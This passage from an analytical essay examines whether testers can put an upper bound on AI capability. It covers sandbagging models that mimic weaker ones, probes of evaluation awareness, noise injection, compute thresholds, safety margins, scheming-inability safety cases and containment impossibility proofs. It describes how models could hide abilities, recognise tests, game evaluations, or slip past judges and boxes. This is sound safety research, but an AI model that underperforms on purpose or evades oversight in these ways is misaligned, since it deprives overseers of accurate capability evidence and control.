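In his model, every agent, whether examinee or evaluator, can tell some inputs apart but not others. Inputs that an agent cannot tell apart form a cell, and its cells together form its partition. The agent must give the same reply to every input in a cell. An examinee is at least as sharp as its evaluator if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the evaluator can, which means that each of the examinee's cells lies inside one of the evaluator's.

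Mahran proves that an examinee that makes finer distinctions between inputs than its evaluator can pass as the evaluator's equal, by answering as if it saw only the distinctions the evaluator sees. Mahran also proves that an examinee that makes coarser distinctions can't hide its weakness in the same way. If it can't tell apart two inputs that the evaluator can, it must give both the same reply, and it will fail at least one of them whenever no single reply is acceptable for both.

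Mahran's example can be reduced to four inputs, each a worked solution to a sum. The reasoning is either sound or flawed and the final answer is either 3 or 8, so the inputs are sound-3, flawed-3, sound-8 and flawed-8. The judge reads only the final answer, so it sorts the solutions into two cells, {sound-3, flawed-3} and {sound-8, flawed-8}. In what Mahran calls the echo test, the judge sends the examinee a solution and accepts any reply it cannot distinguish from that solution, which here means any solution with the same final answer.

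| System | What it reads | Replies to sound-3, flawed-3, sound-8 and flawed-8, in that order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Reasoning and answer | sound-3, sound-3, sound-8, sound-8 | Passes all four |
| Q | Answer only | sound-3, sound-3, sound-8, sound-8 | Passes all four |
| R | Neither | sound-3 every time | Fails both solutions that end in 8 |
| S | Reasoning only | sound-3, flawed-3, sound-3, flawed-3 | Fails both solutions that end in 8 |

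P is more capable than the judge, but its replies are identical to Q's. By passing, P and Q show that they can at least tell a 3 from an 8, but the judge learns nothing about whether either can follow the reasoning. If the judge took failure as a sign that a system was hiding something, it would suspect R and S, which have nothing to hide, and clear P.

A second judge that reads only the reasoning would help this judge, while setting P harder sums would not. Together, the two judges can separate all four solutions. If P cooperates, it can now pass by returning each solution as it is, which Q can't do, so the floor has risen. But P could also keep giving Q's replies. It would then fail on flawed-3 and flawed-8, as Q does, and no judge could tell the two systems apart by their replies.

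Mahran concludes that behavioural tests alone can establish a minimum for what a system can distinguish, but can establish a maximum only if the system cooperates, meaning that it passes every test that the distinctions it can make allow it to pass. Asking the system about its limits doesn't solve this problem, because no test can refute a false claim that it sees no difference, though a test can expose a false claim that it sees one.

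A developer who argues from failed tests that a system lacks an ability is also claiming that the system was trying to pass them, which is a claim about its propensities.

### How far the theory reaches

Discrimination is necessary for competence but not sufficient. A system may tell sound reasoning from flawed reasoning and still be unable to solve a sum. Mahran points out that a system which copies its input passes every echo test, because copying keeps all inputs distinct. Language models can often copy their prompts. By his definition, a model that does so can already separate those prompts, and its wrong answers are due to a lack of competence. The designer of the box would therefore learn almost nothing about a software rating of 7 from the floor an echo test gives. An ordinary test, in which the system has to do the work, gives her a more useful floor.

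The theory also assumes that an examinee can give any reply its perception allows, whether or not it could work that reply out. Under this assumption, a program that can tell any two chess positions apart can play perfect chess, because some rule assigns the best move to every position. Mahran accepts that finding and computing the rule is a further capability, which his model leaves out.

That omission matters when a model is hiding an ability as well as when it is using one. To imitate a weaker system exactly, a model has to predict which mistakes the weaker one would make and reproduce them on every input. Failing at everything is easy, but producing a believable pattern of mistakes may be hard. In the experiments that Mahran reviews, the imitation was often imperfect. A different prompt sometimes brought the hidden ability back, and further training on a few good examples often did. Barnett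 and Thiergart doubt that such training will work for abilities beyond those of humans, because nobody has good examples of them. Testers may also mistake an imperfect imitation for some other weak system, unless they already know how a system that is really weak performs.

Limits on computation might also set an upper bound on what a system can do, which tests can't. A system could perceive everything relevant to an attack and still be unable to work out the attack in the time it has. Mahran's theorems don't rule out such a bound, because they don't cover how hard a reply is to compute.

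His model assumes that examinees carry nothing over from one input to the next, so his results don't cover the many AI agents that keep notes or remember earlier steps. An agent with a memory would have to keep up its imitation through a long job, giving testers more chances to notice a slip. But its memory might also help it recognise the test, and the theory doesn't establish which effect is larger.

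Random replies make the floor slightly less certain. If R guessed 3 or 8 by tossing a coin, it would pass both sound-3 and sound-8 a quarter of the time. If the judge sent each one five times, R would pass all ten trials less than once in a thousand. A bigger problem is that the guarantee covers only the inputs the evaluator tries. An evaluator can check four solutions easily but cannot check every possible prompt.

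These objections make the theory much less convincing as an account of real models, particularly its claim that weakness always shows. They affect its negative conclusion much less. If a capable system gives exactly the replies that an incapable one would, nobody can tell the two apart by their replies, whatever one thinks of partitions. The objections leave open how often a real system could imitate an incapable one this well.

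### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look at a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. They often use a probe, a small program trained to read one piece of information from those numbers. Li and colleagues report that *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used probes to find signs of test awareness inside Llama-3.3-70B. They also cite other experiments in which altering such signals changed models' safety-relevant behavior. This kind of evidence doesn't depend on the model answering honestly, but outside researchers can't collect it from closed models.

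Mahran's limit applies to probes that discard information. Suppose a model represents one input as (2, 5) and another as (2, 9), and a probe reads only the first number. The probe gives the same reading for both, although the model represents them differently. Identical readings therefore don't show that the model fails to distinguish two inputs, although different readings would show that it does distinguish them. A probe that discarded nothing could show that the part of the model it reads doesn't distinguish them, but the information might still reach the reply by another route.

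In principle, then, evidence from inside a model could set an upper limit on its capabilities without its cooperation. If the model's internal states were identical for two inputs, it could not succeed at any task that requires different answers to them. In practice this would seldom help with containment, because a model that can copy its prompt has to keep different prompts distinct somewhere, and we can infer little from that about whether it can plan an attack.

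Internal evidence may be more useful for checking whether a model is trying. Mahran discusses experiments by Tice and colleagues, who added random noise to models' weights, the stored numbers that determine their behaviour. Noise steadily worsens the performance of a model that is doing its best, but models that were underperforming on purpose sometimes improved, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the skill. When the researchers had instructed models to underperform, noise raised scores significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. It also raised the scores of two models trained to underperform unless they received a password. There is less evidence for underperformance without such instruction or training, and it comes from a single model, which had found a developer's note that gave it an incentive to do badly.

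This doesn't contradict Mahran's theorem, which concerns a fixed model, because adding noise creates a different model. A rise in the score is good evidence of sandbagging, but as with other tests, a negative result is inconclusive. If the score doesn't rise, the model may not be sandbagging, or its sandbagging may withstand noise better than its ability to do the task.

Mahran also shows the value of evidence that the model can't influence. If testers check the model's written reasoning against a system log that it can't alter, the model can use that reasoning to hide only what the log doesn't record. Asking for a longer explanation adds no such check, because the model writes the explanation too.

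### What follows for premise 3

Premise 3 of the dependence argument is that no present method gives an upper bound on a general system's capability. For behavioural tests alone, the premise looks right. The elicitation gap can be large even when a model is trying, and testers can't reliably tell how much of it remains. If the model may not be trying, better elicitation can't fully close the gap.

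However, the premise covers every method, and the dependence argument requires only the ordinary confidence that engineers have in a boiler, which is much less than proof. Some failed tests come close to providing that confidence. If a procedure reliably draws out an ability from comparable systems, and testers have independent grounds to think the new system is trying, repeated failure is good evidence that the system can't do the task with its present tools.

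Those grounds are easiest to find for systems too weak to recognise a test or keep up a pretence. They are harder to find for the more capable systems that most need a box, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that each generation is better at recognising tests. So the premise is weakest for systems that are easy to contain anyway. A safety margin, or an argument that a system lacks some necessary ability, could overturn it for more capable systems only if it drew on more than the system's failures in tests.

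## Ways to estimate or impose a limit on capability

Failed tests alone can't establish the upper bound on capability that the dependence argument requires. Developers can impose a limit, for example by restricting a system's memory or what it learns, or estimate one by combining test results with further assumptions. Either way, the bound is only as reliable as its assumptions, some of which are much easier to check than others.

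### Capping memory and speed

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes holding a general AI to human limits. Its designers would cap how many operations it performs per second, how much it keeps in working memory and how much it stores. They might also give it some human biases.

The right figures are hard to choose. Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite estimates of the brain's storage that range from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. They chose a limit near the bottom of that range, calling anything above 10 gigabytes (8 × 10^10 bits) unsafe, because the compressed text of English Wikipedia took up about 12 gigabytes and they worried about a system with permanent access to all human knowledge.

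Some current models would fit under this cap. The 1.2-billion-parameter model that Riegler and colleagues tested takes up about 2.4 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Most of its skill at finding software flaws came from the pipeline around it, so a cap would have to cover the whole system, including anything it can reach over a network.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy accepted that hardware limits are not enough. A system held to human speed might still reason better than any human, and it might redesign its own hardware or buy computing power online. They assumed that separate software limits would prevent this, so their proposal depends heavily on those limits.

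A cap on computing gives a true upper bound on capability for tasks that require a known minimum amount of computation. Suppose a system can leave its box only by guessing a random 128-bit key, and it can try 10^17 keys per second. It would need more than 50 trillion years on average, however intelligent it is. This bound doesn't depend on test results or the system's cooperation. But nobody knows the minimum amount of computation needed to find a bug in the software that checks the key, or to talk someone into revealing it.

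### Removing or withholding knowledge

Developers can also limit what a system knows. They can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning, or they can leave it out of the training data.

Unlearning has proved easy to undo. One well-known method scrambles a model's internal activations when a dangerous topic comes up, which lowers its test scores on that topic towards chance. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning such a model on ten unrelated examples recovered most of the lost ability. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. Unlearning had evidently lowered the scores by hiding much of the knowledge without removing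 it.

Filtering the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text related to biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, and the researchers saw no damage to unrelated abilities. But the models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool would.

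Filtering therefore limits what a model can do from its own knowledge, provided that the filter caught nearly everything relevant and the model can't work out the rest. Both conditions are easier to meet for a specialised branch of biology than for the skills that matter to containment. A useful coding model has to learn how networks, permissions and software bugs work, and a developer can't filter out that knowledge without making the model much worse at coding.

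Withholding tools is an easier way to limit what a model can do. A model with no web browser and no means of running code can only produce text. That limit lasts until somebody connects the model to those tools or runs the code it writes.

### Narrow systems

The most convincing limits come from building a system that does only one thing. An AI system trained only to play chess, for example, does not need to be tested for hacking skill. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 1.0* (2023) placed such a system among those that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, and required no containment for it.

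A narrow system can still be dangerous if its one ability is dangerous, as when a program that designs only proteins might design a toxin. The system also has to be narrow from the start. Training a general language model to answer only questions about tax changes what it tends to do, but probably leaves most of its other abilities in place.

Narrow systems also lack the breadth that makes general AI useful. The dependence argument doesn't apply to a company that builds a hundred of them, but the company still has no fail-safe for general AI.

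### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

A limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, leaves the model general. Under the EU AI Act, which contains the best-known legal threshold, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks and reporting incidents, but may still train and sell it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) describes stricter proposals, under which governments would monitor training above some level of compute and might ban it.

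Compute has advantages as a stand-in for capability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that it is objective and allows early intervention, whereas tests for dangerous capabilities don't cover failures that nobody has foreseen. Before a training run begins, the developer knows roughly how many operations it will take. A model can lower its score on a test by underperforming, but this doesn't change how much compute was used to train it.

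Scaling laws link training compute to capability. A language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls predictably as training compute rises. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives this as one reason compute has been a reasonable proxy for capability. For example, if loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the training compute, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. A developer can fit such a curve to several small models and forecast the loss of a large one. But she can't tell from that forecast whether the large model could break out of a box meant to contain it. The forecast also assumes that she trains the large model the same way as the small ones.

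Because training methods keep improving, a fixed compute threshold would let through more and more capable models. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. An ability that takes 10^25 operations today would, in two years, take about 10^24 at the slowest of these rates and about 3 × 10^21 at the fastest. *Toward a Global Regime* points out that the European Commission can revise the EU threshold without the full Parliament's approval, but after two years the Commission would be choosing a new figure from a range whose top is 400 times its bottom.

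*The Closing Window* warns that if this continued until a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, limits on compute would probably become unworkable. The limits themselves might delay that point. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* argues that restricting compute may slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to develop and test better algorithms.

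Reasoning at run time also weakens the proxy, because a model can do better by using more computing on each problem. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem in one attempt. If it makes 100 independent attempts and can recognise a correct answer, its chance rises to 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99 percent, with no further training. A system trying to get out of a box can easily recognise success, although its operators may notice the failed attempts.

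*Beyond Training* (2026) illustrates the effect with hypothetical figures. An ability might take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass, but only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons at length. The second model would use a tenth of the training operations set as the EU threshold. None of the legal regimes the paper compares attaches any duty to inference, the computing a model does when it runs.

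Developers can also build on existing models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute. Either can produce a model that is much more capable than one would expect from the compute used in its own training run.

A training-compute threshold such as 10^25 operations is a sensible way to decide which models regulators should examine first. It would be a poor upper bound on capability for someone designing a containment system, who would have to assume that the developer used no better training methods than those the threshold was based on, no larger model as a teacher, and no unusual amount of computing at run time.

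### Fine-tuning a model to bring out its best

If testers already have the model, they can try to measure the limit of its capability directly. They train it further on the dangerous task, or a similar one, and treat its performance afterward as the best that anyone could get from it.

Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a model as having a dangerous ability if the model could gain it through further training, tools or prompting for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. Anthropic considered it almost certain that someone could remove a model's trained refusals within this budget, so the policy did not count a refusal as a lack of ability.

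Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers gave the model web browsing for the biology tasks and trained it on hacking challenges. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk in both fields. This is better evidence of a limit on gpt-oss's capability than a low score from the ordinary model would be, because the researchers were trying to make it dangerous. But the conclusion that gpt-oss is also below "High" depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly.

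It also assumes that the testers are at least as good at fine-tuning as anyone who gets the model later. A large AI company can reasonably believe this about a criminal group today. The company has less reason to believe it about whoever has the model in two years, especially since Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

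### Safety margins

Testers who can't measure a limit exactly can leave room for error, by acting when a system is still well below the level they fear. The size of the margin depends on how fast capability grows, how often they test and how much elicitation may improve after the test:

T = D / (2^(i/d) × e)

- T is the threshold at which the testers act.
- D is the level at which the system becomes dangerous.
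- i is the time between tests.
- d is the time in which capability doubles.
- e is the factor by which later elicitation might raise performance.

Suppose capability doubles every four months and the testers test every three months. Capability then grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, between tests. If better elicitation could later double the system's performance, the threshold for acting has to be the danger level divided by about 3.4. If a box fails against systems that can finish 40-hour tasks, the testers would have to act when a system can finish 12-hour tasks.

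| Time between tests | Growth between tests | Margin if elicitation later doubles performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 8 | 16 |

The margin must also cover the time needed to respond. If it takes a month to run the tests and put safeguards in place, quarterly tests need a margin of 4 instead of 3.4. But wide margins lead developers to restrict systems that the box could probably hold. With a margin of 3.4, those restrictions would last seven months, the time capability takes at this rate of growth to rise from the threshold to the danger level.

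Anthropic's 2023 policy included a numerical margin of this kind, measured in effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing. For example, three times the compute and a threefold improvement in algorithms make nine times the effective compute (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026). The 2023 policy aimed for a sixfold buffer and required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, as well as every three months.

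In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning level at one test and has four times the effective compute at the next, which puts it at two-thirds of the danger level. The remaining factor of 1.5 has to cover any training that continues during the tests and any later gains from elicitation. If those gains were equivalent to doubling effective compute, the model would end up a third above the danger level.

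Testing after a set amount of growth is safer than relying on the calendar alone, because capability can rise in jumps. A new model may be several times as capable as the last one on the day its training ends, and a formula that assumes smooth growth would not predict that.

The value of e is mostly a guess. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called for reassessing a model once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. The company measured the improvements in months because it had no metric for how much they added.

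Google DeepMind has a similar early warning system. In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an alert threshold marks the point at which a model might reach a critical capability level before the next test. Version 3.1, from April 2026, adds "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant risks that may appear below the critical levels. These warnings also depend on good elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company only 50 percent for justifying its elicitation methods, because it had said it intended to equip its models well but had not shown that its methods would match an attacker's.

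This arithmetic holds only if each test result is roughly right. METR's highest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 24 times its lowest, depending only on how it counted cheating, and an error of that size would exceed a margin of 3.4. A safety margin is more dependable for boilers, which engineers conventionally design to withstand several times their working pressure, because a boiler has a reliable pressure gauge and its pressure limit doesn't depend on who is operating it.

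### Testing for precursor abilities

Testers can also test for an easier ability that the dangerous one requires. If escaping requires planning several steps ahead, a system that can't plan that far can't escape. The easier ability is usually simpler to test and should appear earlier, which gives testers some warning.

In 2025 Anthropic used this reasoning for AI systems that could automate AI research. It considered a model safely below that level if the model could not independently do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. This rule puts the burden of proof in the right place, since an inconclusive test leads to more safeguards.

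By mid-2026, however, the two-to-eight-hour test could no longer rule out much for the strongest models, because even METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours. Once a system has a precursor ability, testers learn nothing more by checking for it, so they have to find a harder precursor or test for the dangerous ability itself.

Anthropic now writes in its 2026 policy that it can't specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a system has passed a threshold. One of its criteria for automated research is that AI progress has doubled in speed, or that the company expects it to, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Observing a doubling could confirm that systems can automate research, but only after they had started doing so.

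Some dangerous abilities are impractical to test directly. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) notes that a realistic test of manipulation needs human participants. Testers could instead examine three abilities that manipulation may require: the model's awareness of its own situation, strategic planning and an understanding of other minds. The result is valid only if the model is doing its best and the dangerous ability requires the ones tested. Testers can easily be wrong about the second condition, because a system may achieve the same result in a way they hadn't considered.

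### Inability arguments in safety cases

Developers can combine these methods in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe to operate in a given setting. Industries such as aerospace and nuclear power have long used safety cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) draws on their experience to criticise how AI researchers use them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) describes an inability argument as one showing that a model lacks dangerous capabilities even before its developer adds safeguards.

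*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an ambitious example of such a claim, that the system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used". The support it suggests includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests. But refusal is a propensity, and someone who can modify the model can often train it away, so evidence of refusal can't support a claim that covers every modification.

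Google DeepMind published a more careful inability argument in 2025. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend, and it covers the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth at the level of the best humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
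2. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The structure is attractive because the model only has to lack one of the two abilities. Suppose the tests leave a 20 percent chance that it has enough stealth and a 20 percent chance that it has enough awareness. If these probabilities are independent, the chance that it has both is 4 percent. But a single cause, such as deliberate underperformance, could have spoiled both sets of tests, and then the chance that it has both could be as high as 20 percent. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which adapts Google DeepMind's case, lists the shared test method as an objection.

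Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the original case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports problems with both steps.

The reviewers challenge the first step by pointing to accidents in which people caused great damage without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The Knight Capital example is weaker because it falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths. Both examples were accidents, whereas the safety case is about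 deliberate scheming. Still, the CrowdStrike failure shows that one accepted change can do severe harm under ordinary oversight, and a scheming model with the same access would need to hide its intentions only until the change went through.

On the second step, the reviewers judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model performed poorly on these particular tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the two abilities in actual use, which the safety case needs to show. The safety case had not ruled out deliberate underperformance, and it was unclear whether its claims covered the model alone or the model with tools, memory and other software.

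The reviewers also asked how long such a case stays valid. Developers want their models to understand their situation because this makes the models more useful, so a company that relies on a model's inability to do this is also working to remove that inability. The reviewers think the case should specify what behaviour would show that it no longer holds.

Evidence that an AI system lacks an ability can also be circular. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of a test that its designers based on the assumption that AI systems lack the ability in question. If they assume that no model can chain together several software flaws, they may include only tasks with one flaw, and the results will not show whether a model can chain several.

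Despite these objections, an inability argument could still give ordinary confidence about a weak model in a fixed setting, if there is a wide margin and evidence from fine-tuning. According to premise 3 of the dependence argument, such confidence is unavailable. The confidence would last only until someone changed the model's tools or learned to use it better. For a strong general model, the argument depends mostly on assumptions about effort and necessary abilities, which nobody yet has a good way to check.

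Some recent safety cases therefore rely less on inability. The adaptation of Google DeepMind's case finds that many of the objections would be fatal to an argument based on inability alone, but matter less when the argument rests mainly on oversight and other controls. It also gives strong reasons to remove the inability branch. Anthropic expects a similar shift in arguments that a misaligned system won't carry out catastrophic sabotage. Early arguments may rely heavily on what the system can't do, but as that becomes harder to show, developers will probably also have to restrict its access, monitor its behaviour and provide evidence that it doesn't tend to deceive people.

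## Containment and the proofs that it cannot be guaranteed

Containment restricts a system's access, and it seems to depend on capability more directly than any other fail-safe does. How strong a barrier needs to be depends on what it has to hold. A fence that contains sheep, for example, won't contain a person with a ladder. Some researchers go further and argue mathematically that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent system, however well they measure it.

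### Barriers and channels

A few barriers work equally well however intelligent the system is. A computer with no network hardware can't send an email, whatever software it runs. Software barriers and human gatekeepers become less reliable as systems become more capable.

Developers can't rely on complete isolation, because a useful system needs some channel to the outside world. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) points out that sealing an AI in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, could mean giving up its benefits. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who considers a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless".

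One compromise is to let the system answer only yes or no. If the operators also fix when each answer arrives, so that delays cannot carry information, 1,000 answers can convey at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, however intelligent the system is. But this does not limit the effects of an answer, and even one bit can cause harm, for example if a chemist asks whether a compound is safe to release and the system falsely answers yes.

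A persuasive system has much more room to influence people when it can give open-ended answers. Alfonseca and colleagues mention an informal experiment from 2002 in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI that could only talk to its gatekeeper. He reported that he had persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out, but he kept the conversation private, so his report is weak evidence. It is still plausible that the more useful a channel is, the more containment depends on what the system can do with it.

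### The proof step by step

Despite the paper's title, the main theorem in Alfonseca and colleagues' work is about predicting harm, not preventing escape. They imagine a perfect box in which experts can study a superintelligent system safely, then ask whether the experts could always tell correctly if the system would do harm once they let it act.

In one model of containment, the system is a program R that receives an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the result. The system is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever doing so would harm people and allows it to act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and always correctly determines whether running R on D would harm people.

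The proof shows that this procedure could also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for all programs.

1. Assume that Harm exists.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation and then, if T ever stops, carries out an action that harms people.
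3. Running T can't hurt anyone, because T is isolated. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T stops, and only then.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. If the answer is yes, T stops. If the answer is no, T runs forever.
5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, Harm can't exist.

For example, T could search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and mathematicians have been trying to prove it since 1742. To decide whether this version of HaltHarm is dangerous, the guard would have to settle the conjecture.

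Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, reach a similar contradiction more directly. They imagine an AI model that runs the safety checker on its own code, then misbehaves if the checker passes it and behaves well if the checker rejects it, so the checker is wrong in both cases.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent system must be able to simulate any program on any input, and that it has at least one way to harm people. Judging what it would do in every situation would then require judging every program, which the theorem rules out.

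### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a single procedure that gives a correct answer for every program. It has very little to do with intelligence. The Goldbach program would fit on a page and isn't intelligent, and an ordinary laptop can simulate other programs much as the imagined superintelligence would. Even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't provide such a procedure, and we would still need one for a less capable system. So the theorem doesn't support premise 1 of the dependence argument, that a mechanism works only below some level of capability. That premise still rests on the observation that cleverer systems find more ways to escape.

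Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without proof that they are safe. For example, nobody has proved that opening a smartphone app won't set off a chain of events that launches a missile. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that people can be as confident about running a superintelligence, because learning systems adapt in ways that are hard to foresee. This doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

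They also apply a broader result, Rice's theorem, to measurement. It implies that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. Superintelligence would be such a property, so they suggest that people may not know when it has arrived. But testers need to judge only the system in front of them, and elicitation gaps and sandbagging are more serious obstacles to that than Rice's theorem.

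An imperfect procedure can still be useful to a guard. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) states that, for such properties, no analysis of arbitrary programs can be sound, complete and decidable at once. Here a sound guard never passes a harmful program, a complete guard passes every harmless one, and a decidable procedure always reaches an answer. Giving up completeness is usually safest. The table shows how four imperfect guards would handle the Goldbach program.

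| Guard's rule | Result for the Goldbach program | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reject anything without a proof of safety | The guard rejects it | Many harmless programs fail too |
| Allow only programs without open-ended loops | Nobody can write the search in this form | Some useful work needs such loops |
| Stop every program after a fixed number of steps | The guard can run it in isolation for that long and see whether it does harm | Long tasks become impossible |
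| Watch the program and block harmful actions | The search runs, but the guard blocks the final step | The guard must recognise harm in time |

Alfonseca and colleagues write that in the best case people would have to accept a small error rate when judging whether a machine is harmful. With the first rule, however, the guard wrongly rejects some harmless programs but never passes a harmful one, provided that the proofs are correct and the definition of harm is complete. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) builds on their construction and addresses this loss of harmless programs. As its title indicates, any finite set of rules leaves some safe programs uncertified. Programmers already accept a similar loss. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) gives the example of type systems, which restrict how people may write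 programs so that a compiler can guarantee certain properties before the program runs.

The first rule also depends less on the system's capability than most barriers do. Checking a finished proof is mechanical, even when finding it was very hard, so a guard could check a proof from a system much more intelligent than she is. Melo and colleagues see their work as supporting Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who want developers to build AI from components with proven safety properties. The difficulty is stating what to prove. "This program never writes to that disk" is a precise claim, but nobody has defined "this program never harms anyone" as precisely.

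Monitoring a program as it runs has the same weakness. In the proof, the harmful act is a single labelled instruction, which a monitor could block without solving the halting problem. But real harm may consist of many steps that each look harmless, or may become visible only when it is too late to intervene.

### Particular programs and general systems

CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, objects in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers need to predict what particular programs will do, not what every possible program will do. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER also points to formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification,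 which has worked even for an operating system.

Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for train scheduling, whereas a superintelligence would take in the state of the world and work on problems like epidemics and climate change. CSER replies that even a system better than people at every task they routinely face could be designed not to run arbitrary programs.

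CSER is right that being able to run any program doesn't mean a system will run the unpredictable ones. But an agent that could run only code with a safety proof would be safer and much less useful. Today's coding agents are useful largely because they write and run new programs, which their developers can't inspect in advance. CSER also concedes that complex systems may be unpredictable in practice, and considers this a major source of risk.

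Even very simple programs can be hard to verify. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. When they wrote their paper, experts believed that about 40 programs with only five internal states would run forever, but couldn't prove it. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the last of the five-state programs in 2024. People can therefore decide individual cases even though no general procedure decides them all, but settling the five-state programs took decades, and they are vastly simpler than any AI system.

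Melo and colleagues look for a class of AI systems for which such questions are decidable. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation for each input, so it always halts. If its input is L bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2^L inputs and judge every output. For a prompt of 125 characters, at eight bits each, that means about 10^301 cases. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest using a judge program to examine each output as it is produced and replace any it rejects with a harmless default. This filter needs no bound on the network's capability, but somebody has to write a judge that recognises every harmful output, and a more capable network may produce harmful outputs that the judge misses.

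Their guarantee also fails when developers run the network in a loop to make an agent. An earlier version of their paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), explains that an agent may never halt, and that a judge designed for single outputs doesn't cover their combined effects. Limiting the total number of steps makes the question decidable again, but an agent can still do harm well within the limit, and the check may still take far too long.

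### Yampolskiy's wider case

Yampolskiy accepts that Alfonseca and colleagues' proof covers only arbitrary programs, but he argues more broadly that people can never fully control advanced AI. Some of his arguments are formal, while others generalise from experience, and the two kinds need different replies.

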